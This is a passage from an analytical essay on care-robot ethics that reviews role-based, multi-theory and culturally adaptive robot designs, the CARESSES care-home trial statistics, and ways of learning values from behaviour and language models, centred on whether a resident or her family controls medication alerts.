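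Hooker and Kim want to avoid relying on ethicists' intuitions altogether, partly because they see no good evidence that professionals' intuitions are better than other people's. On their Kantian account, a robot violates someone's autonomy when it interferes with her plans of action. Notifying a supervisor doesn't by itself interfere with a patient's plans, even if she would rather the supervisor didn't know. But if the notification would lead the institution to restrict privileges she planned to use, the robot needs her informed consent in advance. Staff should discuss the consequences with her, and she must have realistic alternatives to agreeing.

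Requiring consent is a good idea because it lets the resident settle the question without a panel. But the paper's definition of autonomy is too narrow for a family. If she plans to tell her daughter about the tablet over lunch on Sunday, an alert tonight spoils her plan. The paper's rule also requires only that the patient "has given" consent, so it doesn't cover what happens if she agreed to alerts in March and objects tonight. Defenders of family determination would ask why the robot should consider only her plans and not the family's.

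### Rules drawn from Confucian roles

*Confucian Robot Ethics* (Zhu, Williams and Wen, 2019) proposes that a robot's responsibilities should depend on its social role, as a person's do in Confucian role ethics. The paper discusses three rules by the philosopher JeeLoo Liu. A robot must above all fulfil its assigned role. It should also avoid doing what people would most dislike when it has other options. Subject to the first two rules, it must help people who are trying to become morally better and refuse to help with projects that would bring out the worst in them.

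Liu's rule about the assigned role leaves most of the tablet case unresolved, because it doesn't specify whether the robot is the mother's companion, the daughter's helper or the nurses' assistant. Williams, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *The Confucian Matador*, doubt that such broad principles would work as program instructions, but think designers could use them to judge a robot's behavior.

Classical Confucian texts name five main relationships: ruler and minister, father and son, husband and wife, older and younger siblings, and friends. Williams and colleagues thought that only friendship clearly suited a robot, so they proposed a new set for robots and people: owner and owned, supervisor and subordinate, expert and novice, teammates, and friends. Three of the classical relationships are within the family, but none of the new ones are, so a Confucian robot that used only the new set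 would have no rules about family members such as daughters. Designers may add other relationships, and Williams and colleagues suggest that robots might still recognise family relationships between people, without the patriarchal expectations that often came with them.

A rule of loyalty to the owner also causes trouble in practice, because the person using a care robot may not own it. Williams and colleagues illustrate the relationship between owner and owned with an elderly person and a personal service robot, but welfare centres own the Hyodol dolls, and Intuition Robotics owns the ElliQ robots it lends. Taken literally, the rule would make these robots loyal to an institution or a company.

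In *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, Wen, Han and Williams present what they describe as the first working program for role-based moral reasoning in robots. Each of its rules combines a situation, a relationship and an action, and marks the action as obligatory, permitted or forbidden. For example, a teacher must not give a student the answers during an exam. If someone asks the robot to do something forbidden, it refuses and explains why, using the rule that the action would break.

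In one of their videos, someone asks a robot to make sure that Alex doesn't find out about a meeting. The robot refuses because Alex is its friend and the information is important to Alex. If the daughter were the robot's friend, the same rule would make it refuse to hide her mother's missed tablet from her. If it also had a rule against revealing a resident's secrets, it would be forbidden both to hide the missed tablet and to reveal it. The program lists the rules an action would break but doesn't rank them, so the designer would still need a way to choose between the mother and the daughter.

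The experiments on role-based robots are mostly about how the robots explain themselves. Zhu and colleagues describe early work in which a robot refused to help someone cheat. People thought it fulfilled its role better when it cited what a good instructor would do than when it cited a rule against cheating. The researchers found no evidence that citing the instructor's role made people reflect more. Wen, Han and Williams showed videos to 120 people and compared explanations that mentioned the situation, the role, both or neither. They concluded that a robot needs a detailed understanding of its listener to predict which explanation will increase trust.

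In *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies*, Wen, Kim and colleagues tested whether a robot's moral language could encourage people to follow the norms of a role. Across four experiments with 316 people, they found signs that appeals to a role work better when people can reflect on ethical principles, and that practice afterwards may help too. These results could help a designer choose how a robot objects to a request, but they offer little guidance on whether it should object to the mother's request for secrecy or the daughter's request for news.

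Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020) argue in *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* that a robot should speak up when people propose to break shared norms. In the tablet case, the family may not share a norm. The mother may believe that adults keep their medical decisions to themselves, while her daughter believes families don't hide them. A robot that rebuked either of them would be taking a side.

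### Several ethical theories in one robot

Another approach is to store answers from several moral theories and choose between them. *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Chen, Arkin and colleagues, describes a system from Georgia Tech and Penn State for a robot that helps older people practise sorting pills. When someone makes a mistake, the robot can either assess it accurately or offer false encouragement so that the person doesn't give up.

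Chen and colleagues surveyed 100 members of the public to capture "folk morality", and 22 ethics experts to capture utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, the ethics of care and virtue ethics. They turned the answers into separate sets of cases. Somebody chooses one set in advance. The robot then assesses whether the person is sorting well or poorly and whether they are calm or frustrated, and finds the most similar case in that set.

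In each case, the robot chooses at random, weighted by probabilities from the survey answers. In Chen and colleagues' example, the robot is using the utilitarian set when a calm person who has been doing acceptably makes a mistake. The robot happens to choose deception and responds with a happy gesture.

Random choice would work badly for family alerts. Suppose 60% of the people surveyed would tell the daughter about a missed tablet. A robot that followed this probability would tell her about roughly six in ten missed tablets. The mother couldn't rely on its silence, and the daughter couldn't assume that no message meant her mother had taken the tablet. The percentage would also measure disagreement among strangers, which doesn't show what this mother wants.

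None of the six sets is Confucian or centred on the family, though designers could add one. The ethics of care pays attention to relationships, but that doesn't show what a robot using its cases would do when a daughter wants news. Adding more theories also doesn't settle who chooses between them. A menu offering "Kantian" and "care ethics" would mean little to most residents, and a manager who chose for them would be deciding how honest the robot is with them. Chen and colleagues had planned trials with users but not yet run them when they wrote, so the surveys show what people think a robot should do, not how older people react to it.

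### Who may change the robot's priorities

Poulsen and Burmeister (2019), in *Overcoming carer shortages with care robots*, object to designers making every trade-off in advance. They argue that good care depends on the particular person and that a robot should adjust its priorities while caring for that person. They distinguish intrinsic values, which are the goals of care, from extrinsic values, which describe how someone wants to be treated while receiving it. Hygiene, safety and privacy are intrinsic values when a robot helps someone bathe, for example, while independence, social contact and quiet are extrinsic.

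Designers would fix the intrinsic values and some of the extrinsic ones, such as those that affect how fast a robotic arm moves. The robot would rank the other extrinsic values in a list for each patient and consult it when choosing what to do. If a patient moved quiet above social contact on her list, the robot might hand her the medicine without chatting.

This helps with manners but is harder to apply to a disagreement. Safety and privacy are both fixed in the bath example, so a priority list for extrinsic values can't settle a conflict between them. Somebody also has to decide whether keeping the family informed is a fixed goal of care or a preference, because the mother can put it at the bottom of her list only if it is a preference.

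Poulsen and Burmeister's robot updates its list of the patient's priorities by asking the patient "or their guardian(s)", listening to them, consulting other carers and checking its own interpretation. This is a sensible way to correct misunderstandings, but it is too loose a rule for deciding who may change the list. A daughter who visits every day is a carer, so the robot might move "family contact" up the list after talking to her. She would then have changed her mother's priorities without her mother's agreement, and perhaps without meaning to.

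Poulsen and Burmeister tested the idea with written scenarios about a robot that delivers medicine. A nurse, a robotics academic, a computer ethicist and a computer scientist commented on the scenarios. After these comments, Poulsen and Burmeister removed the robot's direct attempts to persuade patients to take their medicine, then ran an online survey. According to the paper's abstract, people were willing to trust AI decisions they knew about but not unknown ones. This is a good reason to show a resident her current settings and what the robot will do under each. The proposal also relies on a form of "computational consciousness" to interpret situations, but a company could build a list of priorities and a record of changes without it.

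A robot should give different people control over different settings. The table suggests a division for a resident who has mental capacity.

| Setting | Who may change it |
|---|---|
| How often the robot asks again after a refusal | The resident |
| Whether relatives hear about refusals | The resident |
| How many refusals lead to a visit from a clinician | The clinician, who tells the resident |
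| How many messages a relative receives, and when | The relative, within what the resident has agreed to share |
| Whether the robot calls for help after a serious fall | Nobody, but the resident chooses whom it calls |

Relatives and staff could propose changes to the resident's settings, and the robot would tell her who proposed them. A change that shares less information should take effect at once, so that she can stop an alert when it matters. If a change would share more, the robot should first ask her about it in private.

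Memory problems make this harder but don't take away a person's control. Mild cognitive impairment affects nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over, according to Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, and many people with it can still decide who is told whether they took a tablet. If a woman gives a new instruction that conflicts with an old one she may have forgotten, the robot can remind her of the old one and ask which she wants. If she loses the capacity to decide about alerts, whoever has legal authority over that decision should start from the last settings she chose.

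## Adapting a robot to its user's culture and testing the result

Besides a rule about whom to tell when someone refuses a pill, a care robot needs a way to decide how to greet that person and what to chat about afterwards. CARESSES (Culture-Aware Robots and Environmental Sensor Systems for Elderly Support), a project that European and Japanese researchers began in 2017, tried to fit these behaviours to a person's culture. The researchers programmed Pepper, a humanoid robot about four feet tall, for older people who identify with English, Indian or Japanese culture, and then tested it in care homes.

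The CARESSES researchers wanted their robot to be "culturally competent", a term they took from nursing. In *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots*, Bruno, Chong and colleagues (2017) define such a robot as one that stores general facts about a culture, allows for differences between individuals, and adjusts its behaviour to both. They believed CARESSES was the first attempt to build one.

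### How nurses' advice became a database

*Encoding Guidelines for a Culturally Competent Robot for Elderly Care* (Sgorbissa, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2018) describes how the system works. Specialists in transcultural nursing, the study of care for patients from different cultures, wrote short scenes from daily life and listed what a robot would have to do in each. Engineers told them what Pepper could do, and the specialists revised the scenes. They then turned the scenes into guidelines, which they refined after comments from other experts and observations in care homes.

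Each guideline specifies when it applies, which cultural group it is for, what the robot should say or do, and the source of the information. One suggests that the robot ask an English woman in the afternoon whether she belongs to a bridge club or a choir. Another suggests that a robot in Japan propose a song, such as "Red Dragonfly" in autumn.

The engineers stored this material in a cultural knowledge base with three layers:

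- **General:** the concepts the robot needs for any culture, such as films, meals and greetings, and the links between them. A film has a genre and actors, for example.
- **Cultural:** how likely a member of each group is to enjoy or want something.
- **Personal:** what the robot has learned about this resident.

Sgorbissa and colleagues call the estimates in the cultural layer "likeliness" and use five levels, which are very low (0.05), low (0.1), medium (0.2), high (0.4) and very high (0.7). They chose rough levels because exact statistics on people's habits are hard to find. A "high" estimate of 0.4 means the guess is more likely wrong than right. Such a guess is still useful because the robot only has to choose what to bring up first, and a topic at 0.4 is a better choice than one at 0.1.

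### Suggesting a Bollywood film

Suppose an Indian woman in an English care home dislikes films. The nursing specialists designed a cycle of five steps for such cases, called ADORE after their initials:

1. **Assess.** The robot has no personal information about her taste in films, so it uses the cultural layer, where Bollywood films have a high likeliness.
2. **Do.** It asks her what her favourite Hindi film is.
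3. **Observe.** She answers that she doesn't care for films.
4. **Revise.** It sets her personal value for films to 0. If she had said "sometimes", it would have chosen a value between 0 and 1.
5. **Evaluate.** In the specialists' version, this step means judging the effect on her by ethical principles. In the engineers' program, it means checking whether a suggestion suits the circumstances, so that the robot proposes films only in the afternoon and speaks more quietly in the evening.

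The last step lost most of its content when it passed from the nurses to the engineers. A timetable is easy to program, but it can't show whether a suggestion upset someone.

The engineers linked related topics in a Bayesian network, which recalculates probabilities when new evidence arrives, so one answer also changes the robot's other estimates. In an invented example, the robot starts with a 50% chance that the woman likes films and, if she does, an 80% chance that she likes Bollywood. The probability that she likes Bollywood is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, the project's value for "high". She then turns down Bollywood without mentioning other films. Of 100 women like her, 60 would turn it down, 50 because they dislike all films and ten because they like films but not Bollywood. The chance that she likes films therefore falls to 10 in 60, or about 17%.

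The robot would then rarely mention films again, which suits this woman but not one who turned down Bollywood because she prefers Clint Eastwood. Sgorbissa and colleagues included Hollywood and French films in the general layer to serve people like the second woman, but the robot would still have to ask about those films.

### What the robot adapted

The guidelines cover the robot's goals, its actions, the norms it follows and its conversation topics. The robot might greet an English resident with a wave and an Indian resident with a namaste, a slight bow with the palms together. It nods up and down for English residents and moves its head from side to side for Indian ones. Some guidelines apply to everyone. For example, the robot asks "May I come in?" before entering a bedroom.

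Nearly all of these adaptations concern manners. Privacy is a partial exception, because the designers also wanted the robot to guess which rooms are off-limits and what a person is likely to consider private. A wrong guess about privacy could harm a resident more than a wrong guess about films.

The scenes that Bruno and colleagues published in 2017 show how a robot can use information about authority only to adjust its manners. In one, a robot meets Mrs Christou, a 75-year-old Greek Cypriot who moved to Britain at 20. According to the scene's notes, people in her culture respect hierarchy and accept some inequality. The robot offers to call her "Kyria Maria", a respectful form of address. The scene doesn't address whether respect for hierarchy might also affect who makes decisions in her family. In another scene, Mrs Smith, an English former teacher with diabetes, mentions that she sometimes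 forgets her tablets. The robot asks whether she wants reminders, and she picks the times herself on its screen.

A robot's way of speaking can still affect people's decisions. *Does Cultural Robotics Need Culture?* (Mansouri and Taylor, 2023) cites a finding that Chinese people were more likely to accept a robot's recommendation when it communicated implicitly, whereas Americans mostly followed explicit advice. A robot that speaks in the style a resident is used to may therefore be better at persuading her.

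### The user's last word

In all three cultures, the resident's choice of activity overrides the robot's. As Sgorbissa and colleagues write, "The user always has the last word".

This rule is a safeguard because the method depends on the resident being able to correct the robot. If the robot guesses wrong about films, she only has to sit through one dull question. But if the cultural layer also contained a guess that Indian widows want their sons to choose their activities, the robot would follow the son, and the mother's objection might no longer count as a correction.

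But the designers don't defend the rule about who has the last word. They give a source for each guideline and an estimate of how well it fits its group, but they give neither for this rule. *The CARESSES EU-Japan project* (2017) likewise presents independence and autonomy as benefits of assistive robots for older people in general. A defender of family determination could complain that the project studied how Indian people greet each other and what they like to watch, then assumed that an Indian mother decides alone. *The world's first culturally sensitive robots for elderly care* (2018), an article from the European Union's research news service, describes existing robots as "unintentionally" reflecting the culture of the people who build them, and this rule may do the same.

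The team considered ethics. *Embedding ethics in the design of culturally competent socially assistive robots* (Battistuzzi and Sgorbissa, 2018) describes a way to examine the ethical implications of the robot's scenarios during the design process. *The CARESSES study protocol* (Papadopoulos, Hill and colleagues, 2020), the plan for the trial, lists nine ethical themes, including both autonomy and "culturally determined values and preferences", but the list doesn't show which of these two should prevail when a resident's culture favours a decision by the family.

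The rule is a moral choice, and the designers were right to make it.

Survey data couldn't have settled this decision, because a majority view among Indian residents doesn't show what any one resident wants. The rule lets a resident refuse a film, but it doesn't cover whether her daughter may find out what she has been watching.

### Do cultural knowledge bases encode stereotypes?

The Conversation's *Why robots can be culturally insensitive* (2024) describes a CARESSES robot chatting with an elderly British man in his bedroom. The robot brings up the Second World War and asks him to describe his family's hardest experience of it. He replies that his father was in the Royal Air Force and that the family didn't see him for almost four years. The man seems to have answered willingly, but his age and nationality had led a cheerful robot to ask about what may have been one of the worst times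 of his life.

The 2017 scenes contain stereotypes too. When Mrs Smith mentions that it is time for her tablets, the notes cite the UK's "pragmatic orientation". When Mrs Yamada, a Japanese woman, asks for a manual before trying a video call, the notes describe Japan as one of the most "uncertainty avoiding" countries. These labels come from Hofstede's country scores, which can't explain an individual's behaviour. They also add nothing useful, since many people everywhere want instructions for a new gadget, and the robot could simply have responded to Mrs Yamada's request.

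Mansouri and Taylor object that most roboticists treat culture as nationality, which leaves out immigrants, refugees, religious minorities and anyone who doesn't behave as others expect people of their nationality to. Ornelas, Smith and Mansouri, in *Redefining culture in cultural robotics*, add that this definition hides differences within a culture and excludes stateless people. Mansouri and Taylor would still have roboticists use the idea of culture, but they argue that it has no single definition and that different definitions suit different tasks. The roboticist Tom Williams (2023) raises a more basic doubt about whether robots should represent or reason about people's identities at all.

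The CARESSES designers reply that their robot starts with a guess and lets the person correct it. Sgorbissa and colleagues write that it would be "very wrong" to assume that every Indian person likes Bollywood films. In the trial, residents also identified their own culture, so nobody inferred it from a surname or passport. This is a good reply for topics like films, because a human visitor also has to start a conversation with a guess.

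The reply works less well when the robot's first guess can hurt, as with the war question, because the correction comes too late. It also depends on people contradicting the robot. A resident who is asked "What is your favourite Hindi movie?" may not have one, and out of politeness she may name a film she barely remembers rather than say so.

Even when a robot corrects its assumptions about a user's culture, it can do so along national lines. Sgorbissa and colleagues give the example of a fictional Indian woman, Mrs Chaterjee, who loves bridge. The robot concludes that she may like other card games, which is reasonable, and English hobbies in general, which is doubtful. In a demonstration with an Indian character called Kabir, the robot asks about Japanese breakfasts after he has talked about wearing a kimono. It now treats him as somewhat Japanese instead of typically Indian. A designer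 could avoid this by linking bridge to whist and chess instead of to England.

### The 2019 trial

The team tested the robot between February and November 2019 in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. They had planned for 45 residents, 15 each from English, Indian and Japanese culture. *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) reports that 33 residents completed the trial, 15 who identified with English culture, 15 with Indian culture and only three with Japanese culture. Their average age was 82.

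The researchers randomly assigned residents to three groups. Of those who finished, 12 had a robot with the full cultural software, 11 had a control robot with a limited version, and 10 had their usual care and no robot. Robot users had six sessions over two weeks, each lasting up to three hours. They could chat, play games, listen to music and call relatives. They didn't know which version they had, but they knew that researchers were monitoring the sessions by video from nearby.

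The researchers had ethical concerns about medication reminders, so Pepper gave none during the trial. The results therefore can't show how residents would react if a culturally adapted robot reminded them to take a tablet they didn't want.

Staff and families influenced which residents joined the trial. Staff nominated 134 residents without asking them first, because the researchers feared that asking could confuse or disappoint people. After screening, 99 remained, and 35 of them began the trial. Fourteen declined because they were too tired, and three didn't take part because their families refused consent.

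Those three had passed a screening meant to exclude people with moderate or severe cognitive impairment. Under the protocol, researchers asked residents themselves for consent and encouraged them to discuss the trial with relatives. Papadopoulos and colleagues don't report what the three wanted. They may have agreed with their families or asked them to decide. But if any of them wanted to take part, her family made the final decision about using the robot, even though the robot was supposed to give her the last word.

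The table shows average scores before and after the trial, except for perceived cultural competence, which residents rated after one week and after two.

| Outcome | Adapted robot | Control robot | No robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional wellbeing (0 to 100, higher is better) | 83.0, then 89.3 | 74.2, then 74.9 | 82.8, then 67.6 |
| Loneliness (8 to 32, lower is better) | 14.9, then 14.3 | 18.8, then 17.2 | 15.7, then 16.5 |
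| Robot's perceived cultural competence (0 to 28) | 20.8, then 22.4 | 19.5, then 21.3 | Not applicable |

Emotional wellbeing was significantly better with the adapted robot than with usual care (p = .019). It was also better when the researchers combined the two robot groups (p = .031). Loneliness did not change significantly.

The result for wellbeing is encouraging but fragile. About 70% of the gap between the adapted robot and usual care came from a decline among the people without a robot. Pepper may have protected its users from a similar decline, but Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some residents may have felt worse because their neighbours got a robot and they didn't. The researchers also compared these two groups on 12 outcomes, and only emotional wellbeing reached significance. If the outcomes were independent and the robot had no effect, the chance of at least one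 significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The outcomes overlap, so the true figure is probably lower, but still well above 5%.

### What the cultural software added

Testing whether cultural adaptation helps requires comparing the adapted robot with the control robot, rather than with no robot, because a robot without cultural information might also cheer people up. The two robots had the same functions, but the control robot started without information about the resident's culture, so it might bow to an English resident and ask about sumo wrestling. In the second week, both robots learned from residents' answers, but only the adapted one used an answer about one topic to revise its assumptions about others.

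After two weeks, residents gave the adapted robot an average of 22.42 out of 28 for cultural competence and the control robot 21.27. The standard deviations were 2.91 and 4.00, which combine to about 3.47, so the difference of 1.15 points is about 0.33 standard deviations.

We can work out how many people a trial would need to detect a gap of that size. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the number in each group is approximately

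*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the gap in standard deviations. With *d* at 0.33, this comes to roughly 140 people per group. CARESSES had 12 and 11, which gave it only about a 12% chance of detecting such a gap. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.9 points in the control robot's favour to 4.2 points in the adapted robot's favour. The trial therefore leaves open whether cultural adaptation helped, made no difference or did slight harm.

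The researchers knew the trial would be small. They had two robots in England and three in Japan, and nobody had run a similar trial they could use to estimate the likely effect. They said in advance that their results would be preliminary.

The ratings after one week are arguably a better test of the cultural layer, because neither robot had yet begun to learn about the individual. The adapted robot scored 1.38 points higher than the control at that stage, a slightly larger gap than at the end. Papadopoulos and colleagues write that the adapted robot's scores improved more overall, but their averages show a rise of 1.59 points for the adapted robot and 1.82 for the control. These differences are far too small to support a conclusion, but if a larger trial found the same pattern, it would suggest that cultural information helps most at the start and matters less once a robot has learned about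 the person.

The paper is also inconsistent about one mental health result. In the discussion, Papadopoulos and colleagues give F = 3.836 and p = .065 for the difference in total mental health scores between the two robots. Their table lists the same figures for the adapted robot against usual care. If the table is right, the discussion presents a comparison with no robot as evidence for cultural adaptation. The result is not statistically significant either way, but readers of the discussion could easily think it fell just short of showing a benefit from adaptation.

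Another comparison in the discussion suggests a possible benefit. At the end of the trial, people with the control robot reported that emotional problems limited their daily activities more than at the start, while people with the adapted robot reported slightly less limitation. The difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant (p = .066). Because this was one of many comparisons, it justifies running another trial but not buying the software.

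The control robot was also a weak comparison. Few people would design a robot that starts conversations with English residents by talking about sumo. A more realistic alternative would ask residents what they like to talk about and remember their answers. If that robot did as well as the adapted one, a company could avoid building a cultural knowledge base and risking filling it with stereotypes.

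### Testing robots that use language models

The CARESSES robot recognised keywords and replied mostly with sentences its designers had prepared. A robot that uses a language model, as Hyodol already does, can respond to unexpected answers, so it may depend less on a good first guess about its user. Robohub, a robotics news site, describes a pilot in south-west England in which AI-generated personas offer conversation and guidance to older people who live alone. Volunteers from Age UK South Gloucestershire help them learn to use the personas. The pilot addresses loneliness, not whether cultural adaptation improves a robot.

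Language models could make that question easier to study, because researchers can change a model's instructions without building a new database. They could give one version the resident's cultural background and have another ask about her interests instead. Each resident could try both, in random order. If residents' ratings of the two versions had a correlation of 0.5, a trial would need about 70 people in total to detect a difference of 0.33 standard deviations, compared with about 280 if each person tried only one version. However, residents would remember the first version when they rated the second, and researchers would have to erase what the robot had learned before switching versions.

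Such a trial should also record what happens when residents refuse the robot's suggestions. If a robot with good manners is more persuasive, residents might rate it as more culturally competent and also give in to it more often. Researchers could count how many times each version repeats a suggestion after a refusal, and how often the resident then does what she first declined. They could ask her afterwards, in private, whether she was glad she changed her mind.

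## Learning values from behaviour and from language models

People wrote the decision rules and cultural knowledge bases described so far, so these reflect the writers' assumptions. A robot could instead learn values by observing how people behave, or take them from a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how people write about families, medicine and most other subjects. Either approach saves designers from describing a culture by hand, but makes it harder to tell which values the robot has learned.

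### Inferring what people want from what they do

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer decides which results earn a reward, and a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead observes what people do and infers which rewards would make their choices sensible.

Suppose a robot has records of how a woman spends her afternoons. It could learn from them as follows:

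1. A designer lists features of each situation that might matter to her, such as company, quiet and fresh air.
2. The program gives each feature an arbitrary reward.
3. It works out how somebody who wanted exactly those rewards would behave.
4. It compares this imaginary person with the real one. If the real woman sits with her neighbours more often, it raises the reward for company.
5. It repeats the last two steps until the imaginary afternoons look like the real ones.

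The result is a set of numbers that the robot can use in new situations. Suppose the woman always sits on a certain bench, but her neighbours have moved indoors. A robot that had learned how much she values company would suggest joining them, while one that only copied her behaviour would still suggest the bench. But the program can only find values among the features the designer listed. If privacy isn't one of them, the program may count a door closed for privacy as a preference for quiet.

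### Altruism in a cooking game

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Culturally-attuned AI* to teach software how altruistic two groups of people were. They recruited 190 white and 110 Latino adults in the United States to play a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Each player had 60 seconds to cook onion soup and earned ten points for every bowl delivered. The cook in the next kitchen was a computer program, but the players didn't know this. It had to walk further for onions and kept calling for help. Players could pass it an onion, but doing so left them less time to earn points.

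In the first round, Latino participants passed an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and white participants passed 0.14. The gap is about 0.4 standard deviations, calculated from the published averages and spreads. If the scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen Latino participant would share more than a randomly chosen white participant about 62% of the time. The paper's effect size of 0.28 compares the first round with the third, not the two groups. Men shared more than women, and 78% of the white participants were women, compared with 52% of the Latino participants. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers accounted for gender.

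The researchers then trained a separate software agent on each group's first round. On a scale where having onions in one's own pot is worth 1, the agent trained on Latino players valued the other cook having an onion at 0.27, and the agent trained on white players valued it at 0.08. The agent trained on Latino players also favoured sharing more than the other agent did in six new kitchen layouts.

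Next, the agents played a different game. Each agent had some money and a poorer neighbour, both had regular expenses, and at every step the agent could keep its money or donate one unit. The "Latino" agent donated more often. This is not very surprising, because the researchers told the software that onions and money are both resources and transferred the two values by hand, and an agent that gets a bigger reward when its neighbour has something will usually give more. The researchers didn't have people play the donation game, so we don't know whether the agents behaved like the groups they had learned from. Oliveira and colleagues mention that Maasai men play a trust game differently when it is presented as a local gift-giving tradition.

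People's behaviour also changed quickly within the cooking game. Some players received onions from a generous bot in the second round, and they shared far more in the third round than in the first. The difference between Latino and white players was statistically significant only in the first round. An agent trained on the third round might therefore have learned something different about the same two "cultures".

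The study shows that software can detect a difference in average behaviour and express it in numbers that people can inspect. We can learn little from it about families and care, because a player who gives away an onion is making her own decision and bears the loss herself, whereas a mother and daughter who disagree about a tablet may be arguing over whose decision it is. The players were also 31 on average and lost only points. Rajesh Rao, the senior author, told the University of Washington that a company could tune a model to a culture's values before using it there. The university adds that the method still needs testing on real situations and competing values, both of which a care robot would face when someone refuses a tablet.

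### Why 80% deference can mean two things

Suppose a robot records 100 disputes between a resident and her daughter, and the resident gives way in 80 of them. The odds that she gives way are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. A simple model of her choices is

log-odds of giving way = *h* + *c*

where *h* is how much she values harmony and *c* is what it costs her to refuse, such as a week of cold phone calls. If *h* is 1.39 and *c* is 0, the model predicts that she gives way 80% of the time. If *h* is 0 and *c* is 1.39, it predicts exactly the same. So does every other pair of numbers that adds up to 1.39. Ten thousand more disputes of the same kind would pin down the total more precisely but say nothing about how to divide it.

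The division matters to the resident. A robot that makes it easy to give way helps her if she values harmony, but if she gives way because refusing would make life too difficult for her, the same robot helps her daughter pressure her.

To separate the two explanations, we need disputes in which refusing has milder consequences for the resident but harmony matters as much as before. These could be disputes after the daughter has learned to take refusals well, or after she has stopped paying for the room. Secret choices won't work, because a secret refusal avoids both the quarrel and the harm to harmony. The resident should still give way 80% of the time if only harmony matters, but about half the time if only the consequences for her matter. Sixteen deferrals in 20 such disputes would be about 47 times as probable on the harmony explanation as on the other. If she gives way in 13 of the 20,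 the log-odds are 0.62, which suggests that harmony accounts for about 0.62 of the original 1.39 and the consequences for her about 0.77.

Her behaviour elsewhere can help too. She may give way just as readily to a grandchild who has no power over her. She may also tell the robot in private, on a quiet day, that she would like it to take her daughter's side. But the model leaves out other explanations. For instance, she may think that her daughter is usually right, in which case she would probably give way less on subjects her daughter knows nothing about. The recordings also leave out any dispute she never started because she expected to lose.

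Even a perfect estimate of *h* wouldn't show who should decide, because a woman can value harmony highly and still want to choose for herself when to give way.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) uses an equation of the same form to estimate how much weight doctors and language models give to autonomy, benefit, avoiding harm and justice. The four weights can be estimated separately because the study's 50 medical dilemmas set these values against one another in different combinations. The estimates depend on someone's judgement of which values each option serves. When other doctors relabelled the options, pairs of them agreed on 59% of the labels on average. With the new labels, the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for only two of the 12 language models.

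### How a language model gets its values

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text, picking up patterns from advice columns, medical guidance, novels and online arguments about family. Its developer then tunes it on sample conversations, people's ratings of its answers and sometimes written principles. Chandak and colleagues point out that Anthropic's principles for its model Claude include weighing people's autonomy and right to self-determination. Finally, the robot's maker adds instructions, such as "be cheerful and don't give medical advice". All of these stages can affect what the robot says to a woman who refuses to take her pill, but the robot's maker usually controls only the last one.

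Language models learn from what people write, which may differ from what they do. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* cites the argument that Westerners are "individualists in theory but not in practice", because they usually talk to relatives and friends before deciding about treatment. A model that learned from Western writing could therefore give more individualist advice than most Western families would follow.

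*Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) reviews research on care robots that use foundation models. Most of these robots use the model for conversation and older software for movement. Their safeguards are often just instructions to the model, and few studies report how carers should step in when the system is uncertain. There are still good reasons to use language models. In one geriatric day-care unit, a robot's usability score rose from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100 over several rounds of improvements that included adding a language model. There is much less evidence that these robots improve health.

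A robot like this can have its rules in ordinary code and its values in a language model. An engineer might write code that stops the reminders after a second refusal, but the language model still generates the robot's conversation. An hour later, while chatting about the weather, the robot might ask whether she has thought any more about the tablet. Testing only the code would not reveal that the robot could still raise the subject.

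### Tuning a model on simulated conversations

If a model's values don't suit a country, a company can try to change them with further training. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, had a large model, Llama 3.1 70B, play both people in everyday scenes such as a conversation in a teahouse in Suzhou. GPT-4 filtered out poor conversations. The researchers also had a model describe what each speaker was trying to do and whether a cultural expectation influenced it. They then trained smaller models on the conversations and descriptions.

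To test the result, they had each model answer 44 questions from the World Values Survey in the role of respondents in Britain, China, Germany, Japan and Mexico. The table shows how far the models' answers were from those of the real respondents, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, where zero is a perfect match.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.601 | 0.511 |
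| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.632 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.608 | 0.593 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.482 | 0.488 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.596 | 0.552 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.575 | 0.532 |
| Mistral v0.3 7B | 0.608 | 0.603 |

Six of the seven models improved, though some only slightly, and Qwen2.5 7B got a little worse. Llama 3.1 8B improved most, from matching 32% of individual respondents' answers to matching 40%, so it still got most of them wrong. Training the same model on mathematics problems helped much less, which suggests that the social content of the conversations made a difference. The gain for Llama 3.1 8B was largest for Germany and smallest for China.

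A language model invented the Chinese, German and Mexican speakers in the conversations. Its instructions included Hofstede's cultural dimensions, so the smaller models may have learned a larger model's stereotypes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk. In one of their sample descriptions, a speaker is humble because Chinese culture expects it towards somebody older or of higher status. A care robot could learn polite speech from that, but it could also learn that people of lower status should give way. The survey questions don't show which it has learned, because matching a country's answers about social norms doesn't reveal what a model would say about a refused tablet.

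### Do current models side with the patient or the family?

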